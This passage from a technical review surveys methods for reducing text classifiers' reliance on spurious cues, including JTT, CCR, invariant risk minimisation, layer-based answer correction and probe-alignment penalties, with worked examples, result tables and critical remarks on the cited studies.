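On CivilComments, all five remedies are within two points of each other in the worst group. Ravuru and Srivastava's results for a new last layer varied by about that much between random seeds, so the remedies' order means little. Group labels seem to help more on MNLI, where group DRO is 2.5 points ahead of the best method that doesn't use them.

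### Remedies that learn from the model's errors

JTT, short for "just train twice", trains an ordinary model, finds the training texts that model misclassifies, and trains a second model with more weight on those texts. Like AFR, it assumes the cue causes many of the errors.

The earlier beer classifier shows why this can work. If it made the same errors on 1,000 training reviews as in the table of group accuracies, it would get 461 of the 500 positive reviews right and 39 wrong. Of the 39 errors, 30 would be formal reviews. Now give the errors and the correct predictions equal total weight. Formal reviews then make up

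½ × 20/461 + ½ × 30/39 ≈ 41%

of the weighted positive reviews, up from 10%. By the same calculation, the formal share of the negative reviews falls from 90% to about 62%. The cue is now much less informative, although nobody has marked the register of a single review.

#### How CCR works

Zhou and Zhu's method, the *causally calibrated robust classifier* (CCR), uses this kind of weighting and adds two other elements. It first trains BERT in the ordinary way, with a penalty that discourages correlations among the features in the layer before the output (128 or 150 numbers). This is meant to keep the cue and the genuine evidence in separate features. CCR then freezes the rest of the model and retrains the last layer with the loss

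(1/n) Σᵢ (1/p̂ᵢ) × [cross-entropy for text i − (β/h) Σⱼ log PNSᵢⱼ]

Here p̂ᵢ is the share of training texts that have the same label as text i and the same first-stage outcome (right or wrong). Dividing by p̂ᵢ gives more weight to rare combinations of label and outcome. There are h features, and β sets the weight of the last term.

PNS is the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, the chance that the model gives the correct label with feature j and a wrong one without it. CCR estimates a lower bound by setting one feature at a time to zero. The standard bound is

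PNS ≥ P(correct with the feature) − P(correct without it)

The bound is 0.7 if removing a feature lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.2, and 0 if removing it leaves that probability unchanged.

In Zhou and Zhu's published formula, the second term is instead the probability of a *wrong* answer without the feature, which gives 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the second. As printed, the formula gives higher scores to models that stay accurate when any single feature is removed, which is almost the opposite of necessity. This may be a misprint, and their code would show which version produced the results.

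Even the standard bound measures only what the model uses. If the model relies on register, removing the register feature lowers its accuracy on most training texts, so the feature looks necessary. Correcting for this requires giving more weight to texts in which register predicts the wrong label.

#### Results on four types of cue

Zhou and Zhu tested CCR on the category cue in CivilComments, negation in MNLI, an author cue in Yelp reviews and concept occurrence in beer reviews. They reduced the Yelp and beer tasks to two ratings each. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

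| Method | Yelp, author cue | Beer, concept occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| JTT | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| AFR | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| CCR | 88.7% | 93.0% |

CCR did best on both, but each figure comes from one run. The Yelp figures match fractions with denominators of 231 and 240, which suggests that the worst groups had about that many reviews. CCR's gain of 3.7 points over ordinary training would then amount to about nine reviews.

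No single component of CCR clearly accounts for its improvement. On the Yelp data, the correlation penalty alone raised worst-group accuracy to 86.6%, the PNS term alone to 85.8% and the weights alone to 85.7%. Replacing CCR's weights with those of AFR or JTT changed the full method's result by less than half a point.

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, apply necessity and sufficiency to words instead of internal features. They point out that a word's measured effect shrinks when a sentence contains several words that are genuine evidence. In "a wonderful, moving film", removing "wonderful" still leaves praise, so a simple deletion test could wrongly classify it as a cue. Their method treats words with high probabilities of necessity and sufficiency as genuine evidence and the rest as cues, then trains a sentiment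 classifier to distinguish the two. The method suits single terms rather than a style that runs through the whole text.

#### When there are too few errors

These methods have few counterexamples to use when the cue almost always matches the label. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on film-review sentences, putting 99% of the negative ones in capitals and 99% of the positive ones in lower case. The first JTT model made only seven errors on 10,000 training texts. Giving each of them five times the usual weight had almost no influence, and accuracy on ordinary text was 67.9%, compared with 69.6% without JTT.

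Other specialised methods can fail in the same way. Wan and colleagues tested three fake-news detectors designed to resist bias. When tone was tied to the label in training and the link was reversed in the test, the detectors' accuracies fell from 77–78% to 9–15%. Scores that low suggest that tone separated the labels almost perfectly in training. Wan and colleagues instead use a language model to create additional training texts by paraphrasing articles, summarising their factual claims and neutralising their sentiment. Adding these texts made five detectors more robust to planted cues across 16 datasets.

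### Invariant risk minimisation

When training data come from several sources, a cue may be stronger in one than in another. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this difference, so nobody has to identify the cue. For each source e, let Rₑ(f) be the average loss of model f. IRM minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + μ × (slope of Rₑ(w × f) at w = 1)²]

The number w multiplies all of the model's scores. If raising or lowering w slightly would reduce the loss in a source, the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero there, and the model is too cautious or too confident on that source. The penalty, with weight μ, therefore favours models whose confidence is right in every source.

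Suppose register agrees with the label in 70% of reviews from one website and 90% from another. A model that uses only register and pools the data will be 80% confident, with log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. The slopes are

1.39 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.139 and 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.139

The gradients from the two websites cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training doesn't change how much the model relies on register. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) squares the gradients before adding them, which gives 0.038. With μ = 100, the penalty is 3.8, while using register lowers the combined loss by only 0.39, so the total is lower when the model ignores register. Genuine evidence that is equally reliable on both websites incurs no penalty.

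In this example, IRM wouldn't help if register were 80% reliable on both websites, because the penalty would be zero and IRM would behave like ordinary training. It can also go wrong if the websites have different shares of negative reviews, because the same words then justify different levels of confidence on each site and IRM penalizes genuine evidence too.

#### Three mechanisms

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on cues from all three of their mechanisms. Except in the confounding tests, the two training sources differed as in the example, with the cue matching the label in 70% of texts in one source and 90% in the other. The out-of-distribution tests reversed the relationship between cue and label.

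| Mechanism and task | In-distribution, ordinary | In-distribution, IRM | Out-of-distribution, ordinary | Out-of-distribution, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Label-generated feature** | | | | |
| Helpfulness of book reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| News topic | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Film genre | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| **Confounding** | | | | |
| Helpfulness of book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
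| News topic | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Film genre | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| **Selection bias** | | | | |
| Helpfulness of book reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| News topic | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Film genre | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM's out-of-distribution gains were largest where ordinary training had done worst, whatever the mechanism.

The confounding results need checking. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by comparing four values at several levels of label noise. In those comparisons, ordinary training had higher out-of-distribution accuracy than IRM in all 12 confounding settings, for example 81.4% against 77.0% on news topics. These figures average over several cue strengths, which may explain part of the conflict with the table. The researchers also chose the weight using accuracy with the cue reversed, which a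 developer would usually not know.

#### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments used cues that carry meaning. One used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies in which the label is a person's profession and the cue is gender, which a model can infer from names and pronouns. For ten pairs of professions, Grunenwald and colleagues selected training biographies from two sources. In one source, 99% of people had the gender more typical of their profession, and in the other, 80% did. When the association was reversed, average accuracy was 43.4% for ordinary training and 78.8% for IRM.

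Professions that resemble each other were harder. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. With ordinary training, accuracy averaged 28.3% on the five most similar pairs and 58.4% on the five least similar. This fits the log-odds calculation, since similar professions provide weaker genuine evidence. The researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender a relatively stronger cue, so the original biographies might produce smaller drops in accuracy.

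Grunenwald and colleagues used the planted-name procedure of Eshuijs and colleagues on film reviews, with "Morgan Freeman" tied to positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" to negative ones.

| Training | Original reviews | Helpful name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, μ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRM made misleading names much less harmful but lowered accuracy on the original reviews by 4.3 points. With a weaker penalty of μ = 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above the 73.9% from ordinary training, but the average loss from a misleading name fell only from 18.6 to 14.6 points.

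At μ = 100, the average loss was 4.9 points, but this average makes the model look far less sensitive to names than it was because it combines two opposite effects. Putting "Morgan Freeman" in negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting "Adam Sandler" in positive reviews raised it by 5.1. Both names now pushed the model towards "positive".

### Correcting answers without retraining

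Users of a large language model often can't retrain it. Sakib and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require retraining, although it needs access to the model's internal layers. The method measures how strongly each layer favours one answer over the other. If an early and a late layer favour the same answer, and the late layer favours it more strongly, the method shifts the final answer in that direction. If an early preference for "yes" has hardly grown by the late layer, it shifts the final answer away from "yes". Otherwise it doesn't change the answer.

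On the task of identifying 16 diseases from clinical notes, this method corrected 17.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. The method also reduced the share of answers that changed with the patient's gender, from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. It can be used without knowing the cue, but much of the reliance on gender remains.

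### When is a remedy worth applying?

Singh proposes a way to predict whether a remedy will help, based on how a model represents the cue and the label. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's internal numbers, and its weights define a direction in that space. Singh trains one probe for the label and another for the cue, then measures the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions:

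alignment = |w_label · w_cue| / (‖w_label‖ × ‖w_cue‖)

A value of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they coincide. Singh hypothesizes that a cue does harm when the two directions align, because the model can't move along one without moving along the other. The proposed remedy is to penalize alignment during training.

Singh tested this on two language models with about a billion parameters each. The cues were capital letters, the prefixes "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and the natural word overlap in MNLI, all matching the label in 99% of training texts. The table gives accuracy when the cue is absent or no longer predicts the label.

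| Cue | Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | Llama 3.2 1B, with penalty | Gemma 3 1B, ordinary | Gemma 3 1B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 69.6% | 79.6% | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Word overlap | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.3% | 91.3% |

The penalty helped with capitals, where alignment after ordinary training was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. It made no difference for the speaker prefix, where alignment was below 0.01, even though a probe could read the prefix almost perfectly. This supports distinguishing the information a model contains from the information that affects its answers.

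The evidence is weak, however. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses exactly 0.2, which is surprisingly regular for separate experiments. The main results come from one random seed, and the plots of other seeds are labeled "illustrative". In the plots of alignment during training, the speaker prefix and word overlap both stay around 0.1, so the measure does not clearly distinguish the cue that responded to the penalty from the one that didn't. Even with low alignment, accuracy was still 14 points lower for Llama and 11.5 points lower for Gemma without the prefix than with it. Testing a model on texts where the cue misleads is still a more direct way to decide whether the model needs a remedy.

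### Matching cues to tests and remedies

For each type of cue, the table below lists only remedies that improved a trained model's results on it. The table includes dialect, word overlap and length, which are not among the framework's seven types. CR is the word-selection method from the framework's benchmark.

| Cue | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Single term | Swap the term, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with actors' names | IRM, as Grunenwald and colleagues found; CR |
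| Synonym | Reverse planted phrases, as Zhou and colleagues did | CR |
| Category | Edit out the words and check with code, as Ravuru and Srivastava did | Group DRO, a new last layer, JTT, AFR and CCR, as Zhou and Zhu report; IRM for gender |
| Register | Rewrite texts and reverse the tone, as Wan and colleagues did | Added paraphrases and summaries; CR |
| Author | Rewrite texts in another author's manner, as Zhou and colleagues did | CR; CCR, in a single run |
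| Dialect | Compare the same content in two dialects, as Mire and colleagues did | |
| Concept occurrence | Bias@C, from Yuhang Zhou and colleagues | Added texts that balance the subject; CCR, in a single run |
| Concept correlation | Check which passage the model uses, as Chang and colleagues did | Added reviews with one opinion reversed, as Plyler and colleagues found |
| Word overlap | HANS, or edits that reduce the overlap | Product of experts, as Ravuru and Srivastava found |
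| Length | Edits that change the length | IRM, as Grunenwald and colleagues found for film plots and news |
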